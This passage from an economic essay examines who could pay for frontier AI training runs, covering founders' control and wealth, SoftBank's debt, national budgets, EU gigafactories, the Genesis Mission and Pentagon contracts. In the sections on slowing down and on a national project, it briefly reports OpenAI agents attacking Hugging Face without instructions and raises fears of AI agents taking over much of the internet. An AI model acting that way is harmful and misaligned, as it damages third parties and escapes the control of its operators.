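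Musk's companies are still expanding. xAI raised $20 billion in one funding round, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, and SpaceX plans to more than triple its capital spending in 2027. But SpaceX also rents capacity to Anthropic, a direct rival, for $1.25 billion a month, which would be a bad deal if being first were worth trillions. Musk may have had more chips than his researchers could use, or he may have needed the income, but in either case he put an ordinary commercial consideration ahead of the race.

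### Votes, borrowed money and fortunes in the same shares

Meta's other shareholders have little power to stop Zuckerberg. CNA's *Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* explains that he owns 13.4 percent of the company but holds about 60.6 percent of the votes. Meta plans to issue a new class of non-voting shares to raise money for AI without weakening his control. Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) adds that he could approve the new class alone. A board committee proposed that his extra votes lapse on events such as his departure or death, but he indicated that he would not support this.

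Because of this gap between votes and ownership, Zuckerberg can use Meta's money to pursue aims that matter to him personally, while other shareholders bear most of the cost. If Meta wasted $200 billion, his share of the loss would be about $27 billion, and theirs would be the remaining $173 billion.

But, as at Anthropic, voting control does not make anyone buy the new shares. Meta expects to need hundreds of billions of dollars in the coming years, and borrowing that much could damage its credit rating. Its planned stock sale would be the largest in its history, according to Almazora (2026), in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, asks whether Meta can raise the money before Alphabet, SpaceX and OpenAI approach investors. Zuckerberg also told the committee that he would not support a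 large share sale that reduced his voting control, which implies that he would give up computing power to keep control if buyers insisted on votes.

Musk has expressed the same preference, writing in January 2024 that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25 percent of its votes and would otherwise rather build products elsewhere. He held about 79 percent of the votes at SpaceX before its listing. Running several companies also lets him move money between them. In January 2026 Tesla agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI, after an advisory vote in which more shareholders supported the idea than opposed it, though abstentions kept support below half. If outside investors abandon a laboratory, another company under the same control can rescue it in this way, as long as that company stays profitable.

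Anthropic's founders hold a majority of votes through a special share that carries no claim on profits, according to the company's prospectus. In Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the independent trust that elects most directors. Once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms so that a hostile buyer could not replace the whole board at once, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This arrangement protects both an unprofitable training run and a decision to go slower from shareholders.

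All of them are weaker on cash. Geo News puts Zuckerberg's fortune at $225 billion. Almost all of it is in Meta shares, which were worth about $222 billion in late October. Even if he could sell them all at that price, that would cover about 19 months of Meta's capital spending. At first, he may freely sell only a fifth of his new non-voting shares. If both classes trade at similar prices, that fifth is worth about $22 billion, or two months of spending. In a crash like that of 2022, it would be worth about $8 billion. Anthropic's seven founders have the same problem. Each owned between 241 million and 245 million shares in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

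SoftBank adds debt to this exposure. In March 2026 it arranged a $40 billion bridge loan, a short-term loan that it must later refinance, largely to pay for its investment in OpenAI. Its stated policy is to keep net debt below 25 percent of the value of its holdings in normal times and below 35 percent in an emergency. Suppose it holds assets worth $100 billion and owes $20 billion, a ratio of 20 percent. If the assets lose half their value, the ratio doubles to 40 percent without any new borrowing. SoftBank would then have to sell assets or break its own rule, and it would struggle to finance OpenAI's next training run even if Son still believed in AGI.

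A laboratory listed on a stock exchange can enter a crisis with more money than a private one, but the crisis can also be more expensive for it. Anthropic's listing raised more than any founder could have given it, and the company can hold the money through a downturn. It must also tell investors about risks that a private laboratory could keep to itself. Its employees own shares whose price changes daily, and after a crash it would have to pay them more in cash or shares to keep them.

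Even founders who would pay cannot always direct the money to frontier training. Fortune (2025) reports that Zuckerberg's promise to spend at least $600 billion in the United States through 2028 covers all of Meta's American data centres and business operations, including new staff. Much of that spending serves Meta's social networks and advertising. SoftBank's funding of OpenAI is more closely tied to frontier training, though it also pays for answering customers' queries.

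### Belief as a reason to slow down

However, the founders who take AGI most seriously may also be the most willing to delay it. Amodei's September essay called for slower improvement in AI capabilities because progress had recently accelerated and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group that behaved equally badly could take over much of the internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not propose halting training.

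Amodei also wanted laboratories in democratic countries to coordinate limits on the pace of progress. This would address the problem of rivals matching each other's spending, because two laboratories that both refrain from spending an extra $200 billion keep the same chances of winning and save the money. Altman agreed with the call for pacing, and Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk then added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be the most expensive form of caution for a funder, since the company would pay the full cost of training and lose the revenue.

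In November, Anthropic acted alone in moving the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of a training run, from that month to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's protection against theft and its alignment, meaning that it behaves as its developers intend. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, with more than 100 others to follow. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

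Sceptics doubt that this hurt Anthropic much. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company can check the original date or the new one. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month as a risk for investors. Anthropic released new models ten days before its listing, and its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports a group's claim that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier.

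Anthropic's decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June is the stronger evidence that winning is not its only aim. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of its several-month lead as a result. He is judging his own company, and outsiders cannot measure the lost revenue. But a company that cared only about winning would not have waited four months to release a better model than its rivals had.

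Amodei argues for a slower race but stays in it because he believes in the prize. He calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence and induces others to do the same.

This means that *S* can be negative. Suppose a run costs $10 billion and is expected to bring in $12 billion, but its founder thinks its dangers outweigh its non-financial benefits by the equivalent of $3 billion. The founder would not pay for the run, although a profit-seeking investor would. If private returns failed, such a founder would have another reason to wait, and voting control would make that choice harder to overrule.

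## What major states could afford

States can raise far more money than founders can, because they can tax, borrow and, in an emergency, compel companies to supply them. In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out through a national project, meaning a programme to build frontier AI that a government starts, pays for and directs.

### Epoch AI's estimate

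Berg and Ho assume that the government pools private companies' chips and spends as large a share of GDP on compute as it once spent on the atomic bomb or the Moon landings. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, equivalent to about $122 billion a year in 2025. NASA received 0.8 percent at the peak of the Apollo programme, or about $244 billion. The calculation uses the larger figure:

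1. The government spends $244 billion a year for three years, $732 billion in all. About 80 percent, or $195 billion a year, goes on hardware.
2. In the first year, a dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second of peak speed, as it does with Nvidia's H100 chip. This improves by 30 percent a year, so three years of spending buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much as the first year alone, or about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second.
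3. Using less precise numbers doubles the speed, but the chips reach only 40 percent of their peak in practice. That leaves about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP per second.
4. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the chips perform about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

A second method, which extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American customers, gives the equivalent of 27 million H100s and a run of 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho's headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, lies between the two estimates. A run of that size would be about 500 times as large as Grok 3's and about two years ahead of the trend. It would use up only about $50 billion of the $732 billion, because it would take 100 days of the chips' four-year life.

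Berg and Ho calculate that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts (GW) of power, more than New York City's average of 5.7 GW. They consider this manageable because American companies already planned to install 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

Berg and Ho's power estimate looks too low. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion, so $732 billion would buy about 18 GW. Berg and Ho appear to assume that chips running at 40 percent of peak speed draw 40 percent of their rated power, but chips usually draw much more than that during training. Without this assumption, their estimate rises to 18.5 GW, twice the planned gas capacity.

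They assume the project would have money and political support, but they have other doubts about the estimate. The government might start such a project only because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off the supply of chips. Buying on this scale would also raise chip prices, and derisking runs take time however much money the developers have.

### How private spending overtook the estimate

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is three times the Apollo peak and about as much as Berg and Ho's project would spend in three years. The large cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to a Bank of America estimate in LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

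A national project could still build a larger training cluster than any company has, because the private money is divided among four firms and mostly pays for serving customers, while a government could put $244 billion a year into a single cluster.

But the national project would no longer be ahead of the trend. If the three years of spending began in 2027 instead of 2025, the run would take place around the end of 2029. Two more years of improvement in chips would raise the first method's result from 1.2 × 10²⁹ to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, the size that Epoch AI expected to be feasible by 2030 without a national project. Even that estimate assumes that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing each year, but chip rents rose sharply in the year to November 2026. A crash would lower prices again, and a national project could then keep training runs on the trend after private investors had left.

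### The bill against national budgets

The US government spent $7.4 trillion and collected $5.4 trillion in the financial year that ended in September 2026 (WAM, *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion*, 2026). It spent $917 billion on defence (Interfax, *Дефицит бюджета США в 2026 фингоду вырос на 12,2%*, 2026) and $1.05 trillion on net interest on its debt (Collection Industry News, *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day*, 2026).

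The table compares these figures with other states' original 2026 budgets, rounded and converted at exchange rates from early that year. The last column applies the Apollo share to each economy.

| Billions of dollars | Spending | Deficit | Defence | Debt interest | 0.8% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,400 | 1,990 | 917 | 1,050 | 257 |
| China | 4,300 | 840 | 275 | 185 | 170 |
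| United Kingdom | 1,900 | 150 | 90 | 150 | 35 |
| Japan | 780 | 190 | 60 | 85 | 35 |
| India | 590 | 190 | 85 | 155 | 35 |
| South Korea | 500 | 75 | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| EU institutions | 220 | none | – | – | 175 (all member states) |

The comparison is rough. China's main budget leaves out several large public funds, and the Japanese and Indian figures cover only central government.

Any of these states could pay for one training run costing $0.9 billion to $4 billion. Even for South Korea, $4 billion is less than 1 percent of the government's budget.

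A laboratory with OpenAI's expected cash burn of $45 billion would take 0.6 percent of US federal spending and about 1 percent of Chinese government spending. Britain, Japan and India would each have to spend a larger share of GDP on it than the United States spent on NASA at the Apollo peak. They could afford it, but the laboratory would cost Britain and India about half as much as their armed forces, and it would cost South Korea as much as its armed forces. The EU institutions would need a fifth of their budget, and they are not allowed to run an ordinary deficit to cover it.

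Only the United States and China could consider replacing private funding for the whole build-out. Spending an extra $730 billion a year would raise the US deficit from 6.2 to about 8.5 percent of GDP, well below its 2020 level. The same amount would nearly double China's official deficit. It is almost as large as Japan's entire central budget and larger than India's or South Korea's.

These comparisons hold only for 2026, because the cost of a run keeps growing. If that cost starts at $4 billion and grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, and each state spends at most 0.8 percent of its GDP on one run a year, Britain, Japan and India would reach their limit after a little over two years. The United States, with an economy more than seven times as large as any of theirs, would reach its limit only about two years later, after four and a half years.

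### Raising the money

The most direct way is for the legislature to appropriate public money for the project. The government must then raise taxes, cut other programmes or borrow. It would probably borrow, as Belfield expects for a project of this size.

At a 5 percent interest rate, $732 billion of new debt would cost about $37 billion a year in interest. Unless the government repaid the debt, those payments would continue long after the chips had worn out. The 10-year US Treasury yield, a benchmark for government borrowing costs, is already above 5 percent. More than $10 trillion of existing debt matures within twelve months, and if the new borrowing raised interest rates by a tenth of a percentage point, refinancing that debt would cost another $10 billion a year.

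A government can guarantee an AI company's loans without spending cash at first. It promises to repay lenders if the company cannot, which lets the company borrow more cheaply. If the government guarantees $100 billion of loans, borrowers default on a quarter of that debt, and lenders recover half of the defaulted amount, the government pays $12.5 billion. But AI companies share many of the same customers and investors, so they are likely to default together. The government could then owe much more in the same year that its tax revenue falls.

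Compulsory orders help a government obtain scarce goods more than they reduce its costs. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require companies to fill its orders before those of other customers, though it still pays for the goods. It used the law more than 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. During an AI boom, such orders could move chips from cloud companies to a national project. After a crash, many chips would be idle, and the orders would matter more for electricity. Japan, Britain and India have no comparable power over Nvidia, an American company. They must buy its chips in dollars, so the chips become more expensive if their currencies fall.

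A state that can borrow may still be unwilling to. Governments borrowed heavily for the world wars and, to a lesser extent, for the financial crisis and the pandemic. But Belfield notes that successive US governments refused to borrow trillions for clean energy and instead used limited public funds to attract private investors. He thinks governments are more likely to treat advanced AI as a long-term challenge, like climate change, than as an emergency. He expects them to build on private investment because companies see a clear return, but companies would no longer see one if private returns had failed.

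### What a crash does to public budgets

A crash that made the US government the payer of last resort would also reduce its tax revenue. It collected over $2.8 trillion in individual income tax and $381 billion from corporations in fiscal 2026, according to UA.News' *US budget deficit reaches nearly $2 trillion in fiscal 2026* (2026). When share prices fall, investors pay less tax on capital gains and employees pay less on their stock awards. Profits and wages fall later if companies stop building data centres.

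After the dot-com crash, federal receipts fell by 12 percent between 2000 and 2003, although tax cuts caused part of the decline. A 12 percent drop in 2026 receipts would be about $650 billion a year, nearly as much as the four companies' capital spending. The financial crisis reduced corporate tax receipts from $370 billion in 2007 to $138 billion in 2009.

South Korea is more exposed because a few chip makers earn so much of its corporate profit. A slump in memory chips was one of the main reasons the country's corporate tax receipts fell from 103.6 trillion won in 2022 to 80.4 trillion in 2023. An AI crash would hit the same companies, so the government would have less money just when it might want to rescue a laboratory.

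Lower tax revenue does not by itself prevent a state from borrowing. During the financial crisis, investors wanted safe government bonds, and the 10-year Treasury yield fell from about 5 percent in mid-2007 to less than 2.5 percent at the end of 2008. The United States ran a deficit of almost 10 percent of GDP in 2009. An AI crash might also lower yields, but if rising interest rates had caused the crash, the state would face expensive borrowing and lower revenue just when the strategic case for a rescue was strongest.

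AI would also have to compete with other claims on public money. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026, according to LaC News24. If a crash spread from AI companies to their lenders, the government might have to support banks and the unemployed before it considered paying for the next training run.

### National programmes outside the United States and China

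Other states, including US allies, have a reason to build their own AI, even at a loss, if they fear losing access to American models. That reason grew stronger in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. The company switched them off for everyone because it could not quickly separate users by nationality. It restored international access to the more widely used one on 1 July. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the episode with the US's ability to deny access to GPS, which led Europe to build its own satellite navigation system.

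So far these states have spent much less than they could afford. South Korea's 2026 budget contains about 10 trillion won ($7 billion) for AI, roughly three times as much as the year before. That would pay for a frontier run, but it also covers research, robotics and the use of AI in industry. Japan has promised more than ¥10 trillion (about $64 billion) for AI and chips up to fiscal 2030, much of it for chip factories. India approved about $1.2 billion over five years for its IndiaAI programme. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) classifies the programme as "outsourced provision" because it subsidises start-ups and access to computing instead of running a state laboratory.

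Most countries adapt freely available models to local languages and data, which costs far less than a frontier run. About 70 percent of the national projects that CNAS tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. Such projects may give a country more control over its own services, but they add little to frontier training and remain open to American pressure.

### Pooling the bill

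Countries that cannot afford a frontier laboratory alone could share one. If the EU's member states, Britain, Japan, India and South Korea each contributed 0.8 percent of GDP, they would raise about $295 billion a year, more than the United States would raise from the same share of its GDP.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint developer for such countries, which it calls "bridge powers". Its economic argument is that training costs, unlike the cost of answering queries, do not rise with the number of users, so ten countries that share a model pay for training once instead of each paying to train its own. The joint developer would also have researchers to recruit, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI scientists come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.

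The blueprint estimates that the leading cluster will cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028, and that the leading training run will cost $1.1 billion and $6.6 billion in those years. These figures are probably too low, since the hardware for the second phase of Colossus alone cost nearly $10 billion. A laboratory costing $45 billion a year would take about 1 percent of British GDP, which is a great deal for one project but far less than a war economy would take. Abecassis and colleagues therefore overstate the financial difficulty when they argue that no bridge power could maintain a frontier programme alone without something like a war economy. The political difficulty is real, because the government would have to find the money every year, in growing amounts.

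Belfield's alternative is a partnership of the United States, its allies and the leading companies. He compares it with the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies received technology, subcontracts and places in the delivery queue according to what they paid. Several governments would share the debt, so lenders might charge less than if the United States borrowed alone. The allies also have bargaining power, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make much of the equipment and many of the chips that AI needs.

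The F-35 is a less encouraging precedent for sharing costs. The United States paid for most of the aircraft's development, while Britain, the only top-tier partner, contributed about $2 billion. The programme also became notorious for delays and overspending. Belfield himself ranks the allied partnership as less feasible than either a private or a purely national project.

The EU's AI gigafactories are the pooled programme closest to construction. The European Commission opened bidding for up to seven of these large computing centres in July 2026 and put the total investment at about €30 billion ($34 billion). The four American companies spend that much in about fifteen days at their third-quarter rate.

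Up to €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states, but only about €1 billion is committed so far, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The terms in The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* show how the EU's half of the public money is divided:

| | Projects | EU money per project, phase one | EU money per project, phase two | Total |
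|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | Up to 4 | €100 million | €400 million | €2 billion |
| Second group | Up to 3 | €200 million | €800 million | €3 billion |

Phase one therefore accounts for €1 billion of EU money and phase two for the other €4 billion. Member states are to match these sums, so the largest projects could each receive about €2 billion of public money. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a 100,000-chip cluster costs $3 billion to $5 billion.

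Stan reports that each site would have at least 100,000 chips, but the tender may require fewer. According to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*, projects in the first group must start with as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory and later triple that number. Projects in the second group must start with about twice as many chips as that factory and later reach four times as many. If the benchmark is the German supercomputer Jupiter, which has 24,000 chips, each site in the first group would end up with 72,000 and each site in the second with 96,000. All seven sites together would have about 576,000 chips, roughly as many as the 550,000 that Woodward and Rogoyski report for Colossus II alone.

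The schedule has slipped too. In November 2025 Abecassis and colleagues expected five gigafactories by 2027, but bidding did not close until 12 November 2026, and the Commission plans to choose the winners by early 2027. Construction is to start that year, and operators have up to 18 months after signing their contracts to open, so some sites may not open until 2029. The French supercomputer Alice Recoque, which the blueprint projected for 2026, will arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026).

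The public money would buy computing time for companies, universities and public authorities, which would use it to run and adapt models as well as train them. Little of it would fund a frontier training run unless the governments reserved several sites for one developer. The other €20 billion is supposed to come from private investors, who would be the first to withdraw if they no longer expected a return.

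## What the United States has proposed and what it has paid

The US government could afford a national AI project more easily than any other government. A former OpenAI researcher has predicted one and an advisory commission has recommended one, but Congress has not funded it. Federal AI spending goes mainly to scientific research and to services bought from the laboratories.

### The case for a national project

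Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known prediction of a government AGI project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), published shortly after he left OpenAI. He expected officials in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027 as they realised that AGI was close, and "some form of government AGI project" to exist by 2027 or 2028. He predicted that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and that Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power.

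He argues that a company could not do this job. A start-up cannot protect its models from Chinese spies without the intelligence agencies, which he considers almost enough reason on its own. He also objects to leaving a chief executive in command of what he expects to be the most powerful military weapon. He adds that a government project with a clear lead could delay a training run for safety, which competing companies can't easily do, and that only a government could organise a coalition of democracies and stop hostile states from building the same thing.

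The project could go ahead without the government nationalising any company. Aschenbrenner compares it to the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He imagines a joint venture of cloud companies, laboratories and the government, which the laboratories would join more or less voluntarily.

Aschenbrenner's precedents are the COVID-19 pandemic and the atomic bomb. In early March 2020 many American officials still dismissed the virus, but within weeks Congress had appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. After Albert Einstein warned the president about the bomb in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. He therefore expects the government to respond to AI late and clumsily, and then to spend enormous sums. The shock that prompts the spending might be a model that hacks critical systems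 by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories.

Something like the first of these shocks occurred when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The government has also begun to treat frontier models as a security matter, as when the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026. So far it has increased its control over these models but has not taken over the cost of training them. The prediction may still come true, since its dates run to 2028.

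In Aschenbrenner's account, however, the project starts at the height of a boom rather than as a rescue, with technology companies worth $10 trillion and a cluster costing over $100 billion. Officials act because AI progress frightens them. They would still be frightened if price competition ruined the investors while the models kept improving, but they would have less to fear if customers had found the models to be of little use, and the project might then never start.

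In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to study relations with China, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The proposal, listed first among the recommendations in the Commission's annual report, defines AGI as systems at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains. Congress would give the executive branch money and the authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority a government order can have.

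A DX rating would put the government first in the queue for chips, electrical transformers and cloud services, but it would not let the government seize them. If a crash left chips idle, the contracting authority would matter more than the rating, because a laboratory could plan a cluster around money the government had promised for several years.

### Is AI more like a bomb or like electricity?

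Dean Ball, who later helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, criticised the Commission within days in Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*. As far as he could tell, the words "Manhattan Project" and "AGI" appeared nowhere else in the nearly 800-page report. He suspected that some of its authors had inserted the recommendation to see how the public would react.

His main objection is that AI may resemble electricity or the computer more than a weapon. No modern army can fight without either, but they help it through factories, supply lines and communications, and nobody thinks of a missile as fundamentally electrical. Electricity never gave one country the kind of unmatched power that a few atomic bombs gave the United States in 1945.

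If AI is a general input to the economy, a country gains most by using it widely, and its government can buy it from whichever company sells it cheapest. The sum *S* that the government would give up to finish first is therefore small, even if AI is worth trillions to the country. After a crash, such a government would keep using the existing models and might see no urgent need for the next training run.

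Defenders of the comparison between AI and the bomb can reply that both require an expensive step that a rival would struggle to copy, whether enriching uranium or assembling a huge cluster of advanced chips. Some AI capabilities, such as finding unknown software vulnerabilities, also favour whoever has them first. But these arguments justify paying for a lead only while rivals lack the chips and cannot steal the finished model.

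Ball also doubted in 2024 that AGI would require data centres costing $100 billion, because each improvement costs exponentially more than the last. Four companies now spend about seven times that sum in a year, so they evidently disagree. His practical questions remain open: how to merge the laboratories, which of their technical approaches to choose and whether foreign researchers could stay. He also cites the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months and concentrate its chips there. If so, a race between two state-run projects might suit China better than the present race between companies.

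### What forecasters expected

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development* (Anderson-Samways and Delaney, 2025) reports on a three-hour workshop held to estimate the chance of a government project. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, brought together six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They studied 35 earlier American innovations, made individual estimates, discussed them and then estimated again.

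The question concerned a system called AIR-10, which would make research on AI algorithms ten times faster. In principle, one could test a system by giving some research teams one week with it and other teams ten weeks without any AI released after 2022. The system would qualify if judges who did not know which team was which found the results equally good.

A project counted as government-led only if the government both decided when to start and stop developing the model and acquired the finished model for its own use. Under this definition, a project would not qualify if the president could halt a company's training run but never received the model, or if a law only required the company to hand over a copy.

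Assuming that somebody in the United States builds the first AIR-10 by 2035, the participants gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would do it. The forecasters averaged 28 percent and the policy experts 40 percent. They divided the 34 percent as follows:

| Form of the project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of laboratories under government leadership | 14% |
| A single private contractor | 9% |
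| A government laboratory | 4% |
| A company that the government nationalises midway | 4% |
| A company that the government compels by law | 3% |

The estimates were very uncertain, with an average 90 percent confidence interval of 11 to 61 percent, and the discussion hardly changed anyone's mind. Past cases were of little help either, because the answer depends on which of them resemble AI. The government had led 78 percent of the megaprojects in the sample, but only 23 percent of earlier developments in AI. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also cite the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users then gave a 13 percent chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI."

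The 34 percent is the probability of government control, not the probability that Washington would pay if private investors stopped. A government could lead a consortium whose members paid most of the bill. It could also cover a laboratory's losses without gaining the power to stop its work, which would not count as control.

The forecast is also conditional on someone building AIR-10, so the probability it gives the government can rise when private funding fails, even if the government is no more willing to pay. Suppose the government has a 20 percent chance of building AIR-10 first, private companies have a 40 percent chance, and otherwise nobody builds it. If someone does build it, the chance that the government was first is one third. If a crash cuts the companies' chance to 10 percent and leaves the government's unchanged, that figure rises to two thirds, while the chance that anyone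 builds AIR-10 falls from 60 to 30 percent.

The participants thought that competition with China might push the government into a project, and that tight budgets and a preference for private enterprise might hold it back. They also worried that officials might not notice a tenfold acceleration of research inside a company in time, because it would produce nothing as visible as a mushroom cloud. Events in 2026 support this worry. Amodei says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer. By 24 November, almost eight weeks into the financial year, the House of Representatives had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026).

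### The Genesis Mission

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended that Congress double non-defence AI research funding every year, to $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. The government spent about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025, roughly a fifth of the target. Private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

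The Genesis Mission, which President Trump created by executive order in November 2025, is the closest thing to a national project. The Department of Energy leads it. People have compared it to the Manhattan Project, but its purpose is to speed up science with AI. About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money supports 278 projects from more than 5,000 applications. That is an average of about $18 million per project, while a single frontier training run costs $0.9 billion to $4 billion.

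Companies have promised the Genesis Mission another $2.5 billion in computing power, access to models and tokens (the units developers use to measure model usage), according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The AI industry is therefore subsidising a government programme, which is the reverse of what a rescue would require.

The administration asked Congress for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and both chambers rejected the request. A Senate draft from November 2026 would allow at most $467.8 million for the Genesis Mission across three of the department's offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told FedScoop that "we are limited by funding". He sees it as a ten-year effort that cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own.

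OpenAI's expected cash burn of $45 billion in 2026 comes to about $123 million a day. At that rate, federal money for AI would not last long:

| Federal money | Amount | Days of OpenAI's cash burn |
|---|---|---|
| Non-defence AI research, fiscal 2025 | $3.3 billion | 27 |
| Agencies' commitments to Genesis | $5 billion | 41 |
| White House request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office | $1.2 billion | 10 |
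| Senate draft for Genesis, fiscal 2027 | $467.8 million | 4 |
| Four Pentagon contracts from 2025, maximum value | $800 million | 6 |

Even the Senate's sum is only a draft. Since the new financial year began in October, the Energy Department has worked under a stopgap law that keeps spending at the 2026 level and expires on 11 December. On 2 December, negotiators were working towards an extension into late March, according to Hindustan Times' *US government shutdown talks intensify as Democrats seek limits*. The main obstacle was the Democrats' demand that the bill restrict American attacks in the Iran war. If the talks fail, federal agencies will face their third funding lapse of the year (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*).

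An extension would hold Genesis at its old budget for several more months, and stopgap laws usually prevent agencies from starting new projects. The White House can request exceptions for programmes that cannot wait. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) lists the main exceptions in its latest request: more than $20 billion for submarines, $5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence system and $2 billion for NASA's Artemis Moon programme. Genesis is not among them. The submarine request alone is more than forty times the Senate's limit for Genesis, which gives some idea of how much the White House seeks for programmes it considers essential.

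### The Pentagon as a customer

Defence budgets are much larger. The Senate's draft defence bill for fiscal 2027 totals $1.072 trillion, according to Akin, and OpenAI's cash burn would be about 4 percent of that. But the Pentagon has so far spent only small amounts on access to frontier models. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and it has since fallen out with Anthropic over how it may use the company's models.

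Even if the Pentagon had spent a full $200 million in one year, that would have been 0.6 percent of the $35 billion in revenue that OpenAI expects for 2026. It would be about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. All four contracts together would not quite pay for the $856 million run in the worked example. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1.

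These figures omit some spending. Agencies also buy AI through contractors, and the government publishes only the total of its intelligence budget, roughly $100 billion a year. If the intelligence agencies spent a tenth of that on frontier models, the $10 billion would cover less than a quarter of OpenAI's cash burn, but it would pay for at least two frontier runs. Secret funding on that scale could therefore help a small project but not sustain a large laboratory.

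A larger AI budget would not necessarily fund larger training runs either. For fiscal 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, but about $9.4 billion was for uncrewed aircraft. Ball observed of the Commission's military examples that drones and target recognition do not depend mainly on very large general-purpose models.

Contracts of this size could not replace investors. If price competition halved OpenAI's expected revenue and the company kept to its plan, it would need about $140 billion a year from other sources. To cover that, the Pentagon would have to multiply its $200 million contract by 700, and it would be paying for far more AI than it could use.

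### A task force without a published budget

On 4 October 2026, five days after six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on safety controls, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to keep the United States ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. "The risk of not being first is high", Clayton said, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026).

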